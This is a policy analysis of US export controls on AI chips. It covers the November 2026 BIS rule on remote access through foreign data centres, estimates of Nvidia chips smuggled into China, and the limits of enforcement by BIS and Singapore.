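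Chinese companies also rent from the big American cloud providers. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a January 2025 discussion, the chip analyst Dylan Patel called ByteDance a top customer of Oracle, Google and several other clouds. Megaspeed, the Singapore company under investigation for smuggling, also rented computing power to Chinese companies.

There seems to be no reliable public estimate of how much compute Chinese companies use abroad. In early 2025 SemiAnalysis counted about 3 gigawatts of data centre capacity under construction in Malaysia alone, which it compared to Meta's worldwide capacity at the start of 2024. At 10 kilowatts for a server with eight H100s, 3 gigawatts could power about 2.4 million H100s. But the Malaysian capacity covers every tenant, including American companies, and operators had not yet filled the buildings with chips.

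The business that the November rule interrupted gives another rough indication. SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). That is about five times the value of ByteDance's Malaysian project. If all the money had gone on B200s at the same cost per chip, it would have bought about 180,000, or roughly 410,000 H100-equivalents. The real number could be much lower, because cloud contracts also cover electricity, buildings and the operator's profit, and some of the customers may not be Chinese. The figure also leaves out clusters already running.

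Despite these problems, the evidence suggests that rented chips were a major source of compute for the largest Chinese companies. A single ByteDance project has 36,000 chips, while Epoch AI's conversion of the *Financial Times*' 2025 smuggling figure implies that about 24,000 were smuggled into the whole Chinese market in three months. Small developers and universities probably depend more on chips inside China, since few could sign a rental contract as large as ByteDance's.

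### How the November rule works

The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said they had never seen a BIS rule written by anyone else, according to Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. A week earlier, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said that the Commerce Department was late to restrict sales to Megaspeed, and President Trump acknowledged tension between Treasury and Commerce, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). The rule refers to AI as "Super Intelligence" because an executive order requires the term.

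The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a supplier to get a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a foreign data centre that gives "significant" compute to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau. The data centre can be in any foreign country. The rule regulates the chips that make remote access possible, although some news summaries wrongly say that it makes the access itself an export. BIS decides applications case by case and may approve some.

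"Knowledge" in US export law includes awareness that something is highly likely, so a supplier cannot protect itself by not asking questions. The rule also calls for chip exporters and data centres to investigate their customers, including any indirect Chinese ownership.

The requirement still applies after delivery. Suppose a Malaysian operator buys 2,000 H100s to serve local banks, loses those customers and offers all the chips to Alibaba. The operator would need a US licence, even though the servers stay where they are. BIS can require this because US export law treats a change of use within a foreign country as a transfer.

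The rule still applies when an operator puts American chips into a foreign-made machine. Export law usually exempts foreign products that contain only a small share of controlled American parts, but Morrison Foerster says that exemption does not apply here.

The rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. BIS says these systems do not pose the same threat to national security. The exemption matters a great deal to ByteDance, whose video app TikTok depends on such a system.

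### The threshold in chips

BIS defines significant compute as more than 12,000,000 units of aggregate TPP, which is the TPP of all the relevant chips added together. Dividing that by each chip's TPP gives the limit in chips:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s

12,000,000 ÷ 36,000 ≈ 333 B200s

An operator can provide up to 757 H100s or 333 B200s without crossing the threshold. Both chips usually come eight to a server, so the limit is 94 H100 servers or 41 B200 servers. ByteDance's 36,000 B200s are 108 times the threshold.

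A developer with 757 H100s would need more than ten years for a training run of 10²⁶ operations, so the threshold keeps unlicensed rentals well below what a leading laboratory uses. It still allows substantial training. DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which have the same processing power as H100s. That would take about five months on 757 H100s, not counting experiments before the final run.

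A developer might try to stay under the limit by renting 700 chips from each of several data centres. The rule therefore adds up the chips in "linked data centres", sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to check whether the sites count as linked, and to consider separating the computing power they sell to Chinese customers from the rest.

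Fast connections between sites matter more for training models than for running them. Sites without such connections are of little use for a single large training run. But a finished model can answer one user's question in Malaysia and another's in Thailand without the two sites exchanging data. A Chinese company could therefore rent 700 chips in each of ten unlinked places and still serve many users.

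### Existing rentals and the February deadline

Data centres that were already providing significant compute to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue. After that, they may "face future export restrictions" under the rule.

This threat is aimed at the operator's future purchases, because the American government cannot easily remove servers from a building in Malaysia. An operator that lost access to Nvidia's new chips would soon fall behind its competitors, so one that plans to keep expanding has a strong reason to comply. A company that expects to rely on a single Chinese tenant has less to lose, but BIS could also put it on the Entity List, which would make replacement parts hard to get.

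Suppliers have less time for goods in transit. Shipments already on their way when the rule took effect don't need the new licences if they meet certain conditions and arrive by 21 December, according to Morrison Foerster and AIAIAI.FYI.

### Five more countries

A separate part of the rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, regardless of who the data centre's customers are, because of the risk of diversion. A Malaysian company that wants 100 H100s for a Malaysian hospital now needs a licence, even though the project has nothing to do with China and is far below the compute threshold.

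Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt from this country requirement if they report monthly to BIS. Oracle can therefore bring chips into Malaysia more easily than a local competitor. But the exemption does not cover the separate rule on large rentals, so Oracle would still need a licence to rent 1,000 H100s to ByteDance there.

BIS also threatened countries that tolerate evasion with penalties that could include import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower status in the American export control system. Governments in Southeast Asia have courted data centre investors for years, and now have to consider how the US government will view those investors' Chinese tenants.

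### How suppliers reacted

Some sellers of Nvidia chips have gone further than the rule requires. In November, they told cloud companies that they would not supply any chips to buyers who planned to rent any of the capacity to Chinese companies, according to *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). Nvidia itself had refused only customers that rented more than half their chips to Chinese companies. A seller that bans Chinese tenants altogether does not have to check how many chips each one uses.

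The restrictions soon affected deliveries and finance too. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) cites reports that Nvidia asked its manufacturing partners to halt AI server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries, and that Dell and Super Micro told customers there they could not deliver servers already on order. Banks reportedly paused loans for related projects.

Operators that expected Chinese tenants are now looking for American ones. The rental price of B300s has fallen by about 7% in a month, which is consistent with Chinese customers leaving faster than others can replace them. But the fall is small and could have other causes. Since the price has fallen so little, other customers probably want most of the chips, and operators may lose less from the rule than Chinese developers do.

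### Does the rule close the gap?

The rule's supporters have a strong case on the main point. The original controls were meant to limit what Chinese companies can do with American chips, and a model trained in Malaysia is just as useful in Beijing as one trained in Shanghai. Representative Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, told Congress that renting gave China "a real tool to sidestep" the restrictions. TechRepublic's *ByteDance’s $2.5B AI Chip Deal Tests US Export Controls* argued that controls on direct shipments may do less than policymakers intend if Chinese companies can keep adding capacity abroad.

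On the other hand, Washington has more control over a chip rented outside China than over one inside the country. BIS can ask a Malaysian operator who its customers are, inspect the building and cut off its supplies, as the November rule shows. It can't do this with a smuggled server in Shenzhen. A ban on renting would give up that control and push some customers towards smugglers. Case-by-case licensing could preserve some of it, but only if BIS approves some applications, and it is too early to know whether it will.

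The biggest remaining gap is in the United States, because the rule covers only foreign data centres and a Chinese company can still rent chips in Texas. Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies may also build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. Carnegie Endowment (2026) warned in May, before the rule came out, that restricting only foreign rentals would encourage Chinese companies to turn to American data centres. American authorities can inspect and shut down a site in Texas, but a Chinese developer can download its model from there as easily as from a site abroad.

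The Remote Access Security Act, Lawler's bill, would cover both by adding remote access to the legal definition of an export. Cloud companies would have to check that their customers and final users are either unrestricted or licensed, and would face civil and criminal penalties if they didn't. The House has passed the bill, but the Senate has not.

Companies can also try to hide who the customer is. A Chinese developer could rent through a Singaporean company with no visible Chinese owner, and that company could divide the work among several operators. This would be illegal because the rule covers indirect access, but each operator would see only the Singaporean company. The exemption for recommender systems creates a similar problem, because the same chips can train a language model. An operator might notice a change in a customer's software or network traffic, but many customers encrypt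 their data and don't let operators inspect their work.

### Will Chinese suppliers gain?

Jensen Huang argues that restricting chip sales hands customers to Huawei, and restricting rentals could have the same effect. Developers who lose access to Nvidia chips in Malaysia have more reason to adapt their code to Huawei's. Governments in Southeast Asia could also respond to the new licence requirements by looking for suppliers that Washington does not control. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national project using Huawei's AI servers, then withdrew the announcement within days.

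Huawei cannot benefit much yet, because it already sells every AI chip it can make and is short of memory. BIS has also warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips may break US export law, which will deter foreign operators that need American technology. For the next year or two, Chinese companies that lose rented chips will more likely make do with less compute, buy on the black market or press Beijing to let in the H200s stored in Hong Kong. The argument becomes stronger if Huawei solves its memory problem while the rule is still in force.

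SemiAnalysis expects Chinese laboratories to shift training to China and run finished models overseas, according to AIAIAI.FYI. That would reverse the earlier pattern of training in Malaysia and running models at home. The shift fits the design of the rule, because a company can spread a finished model over many small, unlinked sites. But it would increase demand inside China for powerful training chips, the type of chip in which Chinese products are weakest.

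### Legal challenges

Anyone challenging the rule can cite BIS's own opinions from 2009 and 2014. They can also cite Lawler's bill, because he argued that existing physical export controls do not apply to remote access. A company could argue that Congress would not need to pass a law giving BIS a power it already had.

BIS has a reasonable answer. It attached a condition to the export and later use of American chips, as it has long done for chips going to weapons programmes, and did not claim to regulate the rental service itself. Wiley says the rule narrows the agency's earlier position without completely overturning it. The rule is probably weakest when applied to existing data centres, whose owners bought their chips when BIS was still telling the industry that cloud computing fell outside the rules.

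Morrison Foerster says the rule includes "significant but contestable" assertions by BIS about the legal status of earlier data centres that Chinese companies used remotely. If BIS treats some of those arrangements as violations, operators could face penalties for deals their lawyers had approved. The threat of penalties may be enough to make some operators drop Chinese tenants before February.

A procedural challenge to the rule would be difficult because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts export controls from most of the procedures and court review that apply to ordinary regulations. Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that BIS cited this law when it put the rule into force without first asking for public comments. Companies can comment until 19 January 2027, and BIS may change the threshold or the definition of linked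 data centres in response. It could also change them as part of a deal with Beijing, which has threatened countermeasures against the rule.

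## How many smuggled chips there are

Smugglers try to leave no records, so every published total for the restricted chips inside China is an estimate. Researchers mostly make these estimates in one of two ways. They either add up the known cases and scale up the sum to allow for undiscovered ones, or count the sellers in the Chinese resale market and multiply by the number of chips a seller typically handles.

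In April 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, estimated that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate excludes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

The researchers used a Monte Carlo simulation, a standard way to calculate with uncertain numbers. They gave each input, such as the number of dealers, a range of values and specified which values were more likely. The simulation picked a value for every input at random, calculated a total, and repeated this many times. The median is the middle result, and the 90% interval leaves out the lowest and highest 5% of results. A simulation cannot correct a badly chosen range, so most of the argument is about the inputs.

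### Scaling up from known cases

Epoch AI listed 12 cases, from indictments and press investigations, in which chips had left the legal supply chain or gone missing. It excluded attempts known to have failed. The cases involve about 157,000 chips, equivalent to about 282,000 H100s because many were B200s, which are more powerful.

Two cases make up almost nine-tenths of that computing power. The servers in the Super Micro case account for 141,000 H100-equivalents, and chips apparently missing from Megaspeed's data centres for 111,000. Next comes Aperia, with about 10,000 chips. Aperia is a Singapore company that was one of Nvidia's first official cloud partners in Southeast Asia. Its chief executive has pleaded not guilty to running a smuggling operation, according to Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*

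To get from the list to a total, the calculation is roughly:

total smuggled = alleged chips × accuracy of the reports × share that reached China ÷ share of smuggling detected

Epoch AI assumed a median accuracy of 80%. It estimated case by case how much of the hardware reached China. In the Super Micro case, it assumed that between half and all of the $2.5 billion worth of servers did, because prosecutors say that most went on to China and that the intermediary, Company-1, could not store or use so many. The evidence against Megaspeed was weaker, so Epoch AI assumed that anywhere from none to all of the 50,000 missing chips reached China.

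The midpoints of the ranges are 106,000 H100-equivalents for Super Micro and 55,500 for Megaspeed. The other ten cases add about 30,000, for a total of roughly 191,000. Multiplying by 80% leaves 153,000. Epoch AI's median assumption is that reporters and investigators have detected a quarter of all smuggling, so the total would be 153,000 ÷ 0.25, or 612,000. Its simulation gives a somewhat lower median of about 530,000, presumably because it uses each full range instead of only the midpoint.

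The result depends heavily on the detection rate, as the table shows. The last column assumes that China had another 1.2 million H100-equivalents from legal imports and domestic factories. This number follows from Epoch AI's statement that the alleged smuggling cases, which total nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, equal about a quarter of that supply.

| Assumed detection rate | Total smuggled (H100-equivalents) | Share of compute inside China |
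|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,530,000 | 56% |
| 25% | 612,000 | 34% |
| 40% | 383,000 | 24% |
| 60% | 255,000 | 18% |
| 80% | 191,000 | 14% |

The totals at 10% and 80% nearly match the ends of Epoch AI's own interval for this method, 180,000 to 1.6 million. Almost all of the uncertainty therefore comes from that percentage, which nobody has measured.

### Where the detection rate comes from

Epoch AI's median estimate of the detection rate is about 25%, with a range of 10% to 80% in its main text and 10% to 60% in a note. It based this estimate partly on evidence that authorities detect about 25% of tax evasion and 33% of corporate fraud. It expects a higher rate for chips than for some other contraband because an investigator who catches a repeat offender also learns about earlier shipments.

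That reasoning is sensible, but the detection rates for tax evasion and fraud are estimates of something hidden, and nobody knows whether chip smugglers are as easy to catch as tax evaders. A detection rate of 25% would mean that for every chip on the list, smugglers moved three more that no reporter or prosecutor had described. Two cases dominate the list, so the undetected chips would have to come from several more operations of that size or a very large number of small ones. Large operations are easier to notice, which is a reason to think the true rate is higher.

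However, cases take a long time to become public. The Commerce Department opened its Megaspeed inquiry in 2024, but prosecutors did not bring charges connected to the company until December 2026. Some schemes from 2025 may well surface in 2027 or later, so a list compiled in April 2026 would have missed them.

Grunewald cites a report in The Information that may describe one of these missing flows. Two unnamed people who know Alice Huang, the former Megaspeed executive, said she had helped arrange shipments worth at least $7.5 billion that took about 240,000 banned Nvidia chips into China. That would be more chips than Epoch AI's whole list. It is unclear how many of them Megaspeed bought.

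Even if the report is right, the estimated total need not rise in proportion. A low detection rate already allows for large unreported flows. When one of them is reported, the list gets longer but the detection rate also rises, so the estimated total may hardly change. The report is better evidence against the high detection rates in the table than for a particular total.

### Multiplying sellers by sales

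The resale method avoids the detection rate but needs two other uncertain numbers. For 2024, Epoch AI assumed between 38 and 150 vendors, a range that fits the 70 to 100 that newspapers found that year. It assumed that each sold between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. Because these ranges are so wide, it used a distribution in which the median is the square root of the two ends multiplied together:

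√(38 × 150) ≈ 75 vendors

√(204 × 12,000) ≈ 1,565 chips each

Multiplying the two gives about 118,000 chips. This leaves out chips that some buyers import themselves through shell companies. Epoch AI's median assumption is that 82% of smuggled chips pass through dealers and brokers, which raises the total to about 144,000 (118,000 ÷ 0.82).

This calculation is probably a little low. A typical vendor in the assumed distribution sells 1,565 chips, but the average is about 2,700 because a few vendors sell many thousands. If every vendor's sales varied independently, the market total would be about 200,000 chips before the adjustment for direct imports. Epoch AI assumed that vendors' sales partly rise and fall together, so its result should fall between the two totals.

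For 2025 it widened the range to 20–200 vendors, because fewer journalists had counted them. It also allowed for much larger dealers, such as Gate of the Era in Anhui, during the US ban on the H20. For the two years combined, this method gives a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

The number of chips per vendor is the weakest input, since the top of the range is almost 60 times the bottom. Even honest sales figures could count chips twice if brokers supply the shops. If a broker sold 200 chips to a shop that resold them, the two would report 400 sales, although only 200 chips had entered the country. However, reporters are unlikely to have found every seller, which would make the estimate too low.

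### How the two results became one

Epoch AI combined the two methods by drawing a result from each simulation, averaging them, and repeating this many times. It gave the diversion results more weight because the indictments contain specific quantities.

The combined median of 660,000 is above 615,000, the midpoint of the separate medians of 530,000 and 700,000, even though the lower estimate gets more weight. This is because both distributions have a long tail of very high results. For example, suppose two methods could each give 100, 200 or 900 with equal probability. Each has a median of 200, but averaging one result from each gives nine possible averages with a median of 500, because any average that includes a 900 is at least 500.

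Epoch AI acknowledges this effect and says that averaging also narrows the interval. Averaging may not be the right choice, because both methods are supposed to measure the same quantity. Pooling all the results from both simulations would put the median between 530,000 and 700,000, probably near 600,000, and give a wider interval. The change is small compared with the existing uncertainty, but it is a reason not to treat 660,000 as precise.

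### The CNAS and ChinaTalk estimates

*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a report by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, gives a median estimate of about 140,000 AI chips smuggled into China in 2024. The range runs from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. CNAS researchers simulated two smuggling routes. In one, shell companies bought small numbers of chips from resellers in third countries. In the other, smugglers set up real cloud companies, bought chips in bulk from server makers and sent some of them on to China. The estimate predates the Super Micro charges, which describe bulk buying by a purported end user.

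The CNAS researchers also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. When sellers gave their stock, server listings averaged around 1,200 chips and single-card listings around 400. That implied about 100,000 H100s in December 2024, though CNAS calls the data patchy and likely unreliable. The founder of a Chinese start-up had independently guessed that there were more than 100,000 H100s in the country.

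Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, later used the CNAS figure to project smuggling in 2025. Zakaria's cumulative estimate is 452,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 194,000 to 1.3 million. Epoch AI compared the three sets of results, with 90% intervals in brackets:

| Period | Estimate | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | CNAS | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) |
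| 2024 | Epoch AI | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| 2025 | Zakaria | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) |
| 2025 | Epoch AI | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1,289,000) |
| Through 2025 | CNAS and Zakaria combined | 378,000 (191,000–1,012,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Through 2025 | Epoch AI | 466,000 (211,000–1,086,000) | 663,000 (294,000–1,593,000) |

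Epoch AI's cumulative chip count is 23% higher than CNAS's, but its total in H100-equivalents is 47% higher. Most of the extra difference comes from different assumptions about which chips were smuggled. For 2024, CNAS assumed that about 67% of the chips were H100s or H200s and the rest were A100s, which count as 0.3 H100-equivalents each. Epoch AI assumed that about 83% were H100s or H200s.

The assumed mix of chips matters even more for 2025, because a B200 counts as 2.3 H100s. Epoch AI assumed that about half of that year's chips were Blackwells, while Zakaria's totals imply about a third. Epoch AI's assumption is better supported. The *Financial Times* found in mid-2025 that the B200 was the most sought-after chip on the black market and widely available, and the Super Micro indictment describes B200 shipments from that April.

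The three estimates share much of their evidence, so they do not independently confirm one another. Zakaria started from the CNAS result. Epoch AI took its 2024 vendor count and its sales per vendor from CNAS, and used many of the same newspaper reports. If CNAS was wrong about how much a vendor sells, all three estimates are wrong in the same direction. Epoch AI's list of diversion cases is the most independent part of the evidence, since it relies mainly on American prosecutions and investigations published after the CNAS paper.

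### Smuggled chips as a share of China's compute

If smugglers brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents and about 1.2 million came from other sources, smuggled chips made up roughly a third of the AI compute inside China at the end of 2025. The share would be about 19% at the bottom of Epoch AI's interval and 57% at the top, which is more than legal imports and domestic production combined. Epoch AI estimates that all the H20s China imported before the American ban amounted to about 220,000 H100-equivalents, a third of its central estimate for smuggled chips. But the smuggled chips would be only about 3% of the world's AI compute at the time, comparable to what the American developer xAI had.

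CNAS gives much lower shares than Epoch AI. Its median estimates were that smuggled chips made up about 10% of the training capacity China acquired in 2024 and 6% of the capacity for running models, with wide intervals of 1% to 40% and 1% to 30%. The share was probably lower for running models because legally imported H20s added more capacity for that than for training. CNAS's shares are lower than Epoch AI's because it covered one year, used a smaller smuggling estimate, and wrote before most of the evidence on Blackwells appeared.

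Counting rented chips lowers the smuggled share. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts the total available to Chinese companies, including chips they use remotely, at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 1.8 to 4.8 million. Zakaria's 452,000 is 16% of that total, and Epoch AI's 660,000 is 24%. A journalist could therefore accurately report that smuggling supplies a third, a quarter or a sixth of China's compute, depending on the estimate used and whether rented chips are counted.

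Grunewald, who co-wrote the CNAS paper, concluded in November 2026 that smuggled and rented chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI compute. This combined figure is more useful for judging the controls as a whole, but it does not separate smuggling, which is illegal, from renting, which is mostly legal.

### Unproven allegations

Most of the chips on Epoch AI's list are included because of allegations that no court has tested. Hao Global's 1,776 H100s, which the company's owner admitted smuggling, are less than 1% of the total. A broker has pleaded guilty in the Super Micro case, but the plea does not establish how many servers reached China.

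A sceptic could accept only the $510 million worth of Super Micro servers that prosecutors specifically say reached China, and nothing from Megaspeed. The known cases would come to about 47,000 H100-equivalents after the adjustment for accuracy. If 25% of smuggled chips are detected, the total would be about 188,000, well below Epoch AI's 290,000 but still substantial. That standard is probably too strict, because the $510 million covers only three weeks of an alleged two-year scheme.

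The Megaspeed number is more doubtful. It comes from an audit in late 2025, when Nvidia found about 86,000 of the 136,000 chips that Megaspeed had imported. Nvidia later said it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips, and Jensen Huang said the company had "counted every one", according to Grunewald. Nvidia has not said how many chips it found in those warehouses. It told American officials that it had visited eight data centre operators, but two of them said they did not have Megaspeed's servers.

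If Nvidia is right that none of Megaspeed's chips are missing, the company's 111,000 H100-equivalents should come off the list. With the other assumptions unchanged, the total calculated above would fall from 612,000 to about 434,000. If all 50,000 chips went to China, it would rise to about 790,000. The total changes this much because dividing by 25% makes every error four times as large.

### Do the two largest cases overlap?

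In April 2026, Epoch AI added the Super Micro and Megaspeed chips together because the two groups appeared to be separate. News reports suggested that Megaspeed got its hardware directly from Nvidia and from another server maker, Aivres.

The indictment of December 2026 weakens that assumption. Prosecutors now allege that the Super Micro defendants diverted servers on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers, so the same hardware could be in both totals. Company-1 and Megaspeed still appear to be different companies, and Grunewald identifies the intermediary in the Super Micro case as OBON, a firm in Bangkok.

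The alleged order through a Japanese company, which links them most clearly, is not very large compared with these estimates. Only some of its roughly 1,000 servers contained Blackwell chips, according to Farrell (2026), in *DOJ links Megaspeed to multibillion-dollar Nvidia-chip smuggling scheme*. Even if all of them had, their 8,000 B200s would be equivalent to about 18,000 H100s, or 6% of Epoch AI's list.

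Those servers may be separate from the Super Micro total. The original $2.5 billion covered only Company-1's purchases, so this order would normally be added to it. However, The Straits Times' *US alleges Chinese CEO worked with S’pore-based Megaspeed to divert Nvidia technology* (2026) describes the new indictment as alleging a scheme worth more than $2.5 billion in which all three defendants took part. The public accounts do not make clear whether that figure now includes Megaspeed's orders.

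A complete overlap is unlikely. Super Micro says it blocked Megaspeed from February 2025, and most of the missing Megaspeed chips seem to be Blackwells, which server makers were only starting to ship in large numbers around then. For a complete overlap, Megaspeed would have had to get nearly all of them from Super Micro through intermediaries. If it did, the estimate would be the same as if Megaspeed were left off the list.

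The indictment is also a reason to raise the estimate. Epoch AI allowed for the possibility that no Megaspeed chips had reached China, but prosecutors now say that servers bought for Megaspeed and its customers went there. Prosecutors have not charged Megaspeed itself, according to The Straits Times. The new evidence probably raises the expected number of Megaspeed chips in China by at least as much as the possible double counting lowers the total.

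### A check from trade statistics

Researchers can use trade statistics to test the estimates without relying on allegations or dealers. When one country sells goods to another, both record the shipment, so a large gap between the two records may mean that someone misdeclared the goods or their destination.

China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, a separate analysis published by Epoch AI, Juniewicz considers this pattern consistent with large-scale smuggling. Smuggling would make Malaysia's figure the lower one, because an exporter has to hide the destination from Malaysian and American officials, while the Chinese importer can declare the servers openly.

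The $3.2 billion gap would buy about 94,000 chips at the $34,000 average that Megaspeed paid, or a fifth of the number that Epoch AI thinks smugglers brought in by all routes. This makes the lowest estimates harder to believe, but it does not confirm the central estimate, since much of the trade went through other countries.

Part of the gap has innocent explanations. China generally records where goods were made, while Malaysia may record the first place they go. A server that travels legally from Malaysia to Hong Kong and then to Shenzhen could therefore appear in Chinese data as an import from Malaysia but in Malaysian data as an export to Hong Kong. Many servers also contain no restricted chips. But customs records would not show servers that smugglers hid from Chinese officials too, or declared as something else.

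### Estimates for 2026

No estimate comparable to Epoch AI's appears to have been published for smuggling in 2026. If smugglers kept up the 2025 pace of 480,000 H100-equivalents a year, the cumulative total would reach about 1.1 million by the end of 2026. But Epoch AI thought the disruption of several large smuggling operations might reduce the flow, and the rise in black-market prices does not show whether it did.

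The closest thing to a newer total is a December 2026 SemiAnalysis article, in which Nanos and colleagues wrote that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had ended up in China. That much power could run 1.2 million H100s, at 10 kilowatts per eight-chip server, or about 860,000 B200s, at 14 kilowatts per eight-chip server. Those B200s would have the computing power of nearly 2 million H100s. Both chip counts would be lower if the 1.5 gigawatts includes cooling.

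If the SemiAnalysis figure runs to late 2026 and counts only smuggled chips, it suggests that smuggling continued at the 2025 pace or faster, or that Epoch AI's central estimate for the earlier years was too low. The total would also be near or above the top of Epoch AI's interval for the end of 2025. SemiAnalysis sells data on the chip industry and may know about shipments that never appear in indictments, but outsiders cannot check its count as they can Epoch AI's assumptions.

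Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China under the new American licences by November 2026. Even if smugglers brought in a tenth as much computing power that year as Epoch AI thinks they did in 2025, they would have supplied more than those licensed imports.

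## How governments try to stop the trade

Governments have as much trouble finding smuggled chips as researchers have counting them, largely because export controls apply when someone sells or ships a chip. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) notes that the controls rely on officials being able to check who uses a chip after the sale and spot shipments through third countries, but the controls provide no way to do either.

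### Why smuggling is hard to detect

Nvidia's chips reach customers through server makers, a few large distributors and many small resellers. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) explains that Nvidia and the server makers are not liable for what a reseller does later unless they knew it planned to divert the chips. Foreign resellers are liable too, but American investigators usually need a foreign government's help to search a reseller's office or arrest its owner.

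The goods are also easy to move. A plug-in H100 weighs less than two kilograms and fits in hand luggage. An eight-chip H100 server weighs about 170 kilograms packed for shipping. Prosecutors say $510 million worth of hardware reached China in the Super Micro case. That would be about 1,900 such servers, which three large cargo planes could carry. Singapore's airport handles that much freight in about an hour and a half.

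### BIS and its inspectors

BIS has roughly 600 employees to license and police American exports of everything from machine tools to AI chips. Congress gave it $191 million for 2025 and about $235 million for 2026, less than half the value of the servers that allegedly went to China in those three weeks. The Trump administration has asked for $450 million for fiscal year 2027. Avellar and Grunewald think even that would leave BIS short of resources, and they also blame its outdated technology.

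As of 2025, BIS had about a dozen export control officers posted abroad. One, in Singapore, covered most of Southeast Asia, Australia and New Zealand. BIS also sends agents from the United States on short inspection trips, and American diplomats do some checks for it. Together they carry out somewhat more than a thousand end-use checks a year for all controlled goods.

An officer may visit a buyer before BIS grants a licence, to see whether the business is real, or after delivery, to see whether the goods are there. The host government usually has to agree. Under a policy from October 2022, if a government blocks a check for 60 days, BIS can put the buyer on its Unverified List, which makes exports to it harder. After another 60 days without a check, BIS can move the buyer to the Entity List.

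An inspector needs to know which chips should be in the building. BIS has quantities and buyers' names from licence applications and export filings, but these cover past shipments and don't show what a data centre holds today. BIS has even less information about many of the servers at issue, because until November 2026 most buyers in Malaysia or Singapore needed no licence, and a server shipped from Taiwan to Malaysia does not generate an American customs filing.

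Inspectors can also be deceived, as allegedly happened with replica servers in the Super Micro case. Avellar and Grunewald add that, according to the indictment, one defendant posed as an assistant from the facility's law firm during the inspection. They recommend that inspectors get the names and credentials of company representatives in advance and test whether the machines work. Labels are easy to forge, but each advanced chip also contains a secret cryptographic key that can identify it when it is switched on.

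One proposal is for the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to pick a few chips at random by serial number and ask their owners to send them to an American embassy within 24 to 48 hours. If an operator had diverted a tenth of its chips and BIS asked for ten, the operator would have a 35% chance of still having all of them (0.9¹⁰). If BIS asked for 30, the chance would fall to 4%. Data centres already replace faulty chips, so the disruption would be modest, but BIS would first need a registry of chips and their owners, which it does not have.

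### Penalties and profits

Anyone who wilfully breaks the controls faces up to 20 years in prison and a criminal fine of up to $1 million per violation. BIS can also impose civil penalties without proving intent, up to about $374,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. In February 2026 the chip-equipment maker Applied Materials agreed to pay about $252 million, twice the value of the equipment it had shipped to SMIC without licences.

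The flat amount would not deter many smugglers. In April 2026 a smuggler could sell a $550,000 B300 server in China at a markup of about $475,000. The penalty based on value is more serious. Suppose a smuggler who gets caught loses the server and pays twice its American price, a total loss of $1.65 million. If *p* is the chance of getting caught, the smuggler breaks even when

p × 1,650,000 = (1 − p) × 475,000

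which gives a *p* of about 22%. At November's price of about $2.8 million, the markup is $2.25 million and the break-even chance rises to 58%. These figures ignore shipping costs, middlemen's fees and prison. Even so, they show how a shortage in China can cancel out the effect of tougher enforcement, because the same fine deters less when the markup is higher.

Smugglers who are caught may also avoid paying such a fine. Two of the four defendants in the Super Micro case are fugitives, and the US government can do little to collect from a trader in Shenzhen. Prison is a much greater threat to American citizens and to people who travel. Large companies have the most to lose, because BIS can bar them from handling any American goods.

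The Senate also passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act on 20 May 2026 and sent it to the House, according to Congress Docket's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*. The bill would raise the chance of catching violators by paying and protecting whistleblowers who report export violations to BIS. That seems a sensible use of a small budget, since a warehouse worker or sales manager may know about a scheme long before an inspector does.

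### Singapore

Because breaking American export rules is not automatically a crime in Singapore, prosecutors there have relied on fraud law. In February 2025 they charged three men with deceiving server suppliers about who would use the equipment. The servers, which came from Dell and Super Micro and may have contained Nvidia chips, went to Singapore companies that then exported them to Malaysia, according to *Nvidia chips case* (Chua, 2026). By July 2026 prosecutors had charged four companies and four people, and the authorities had seized S$56 million in assets.

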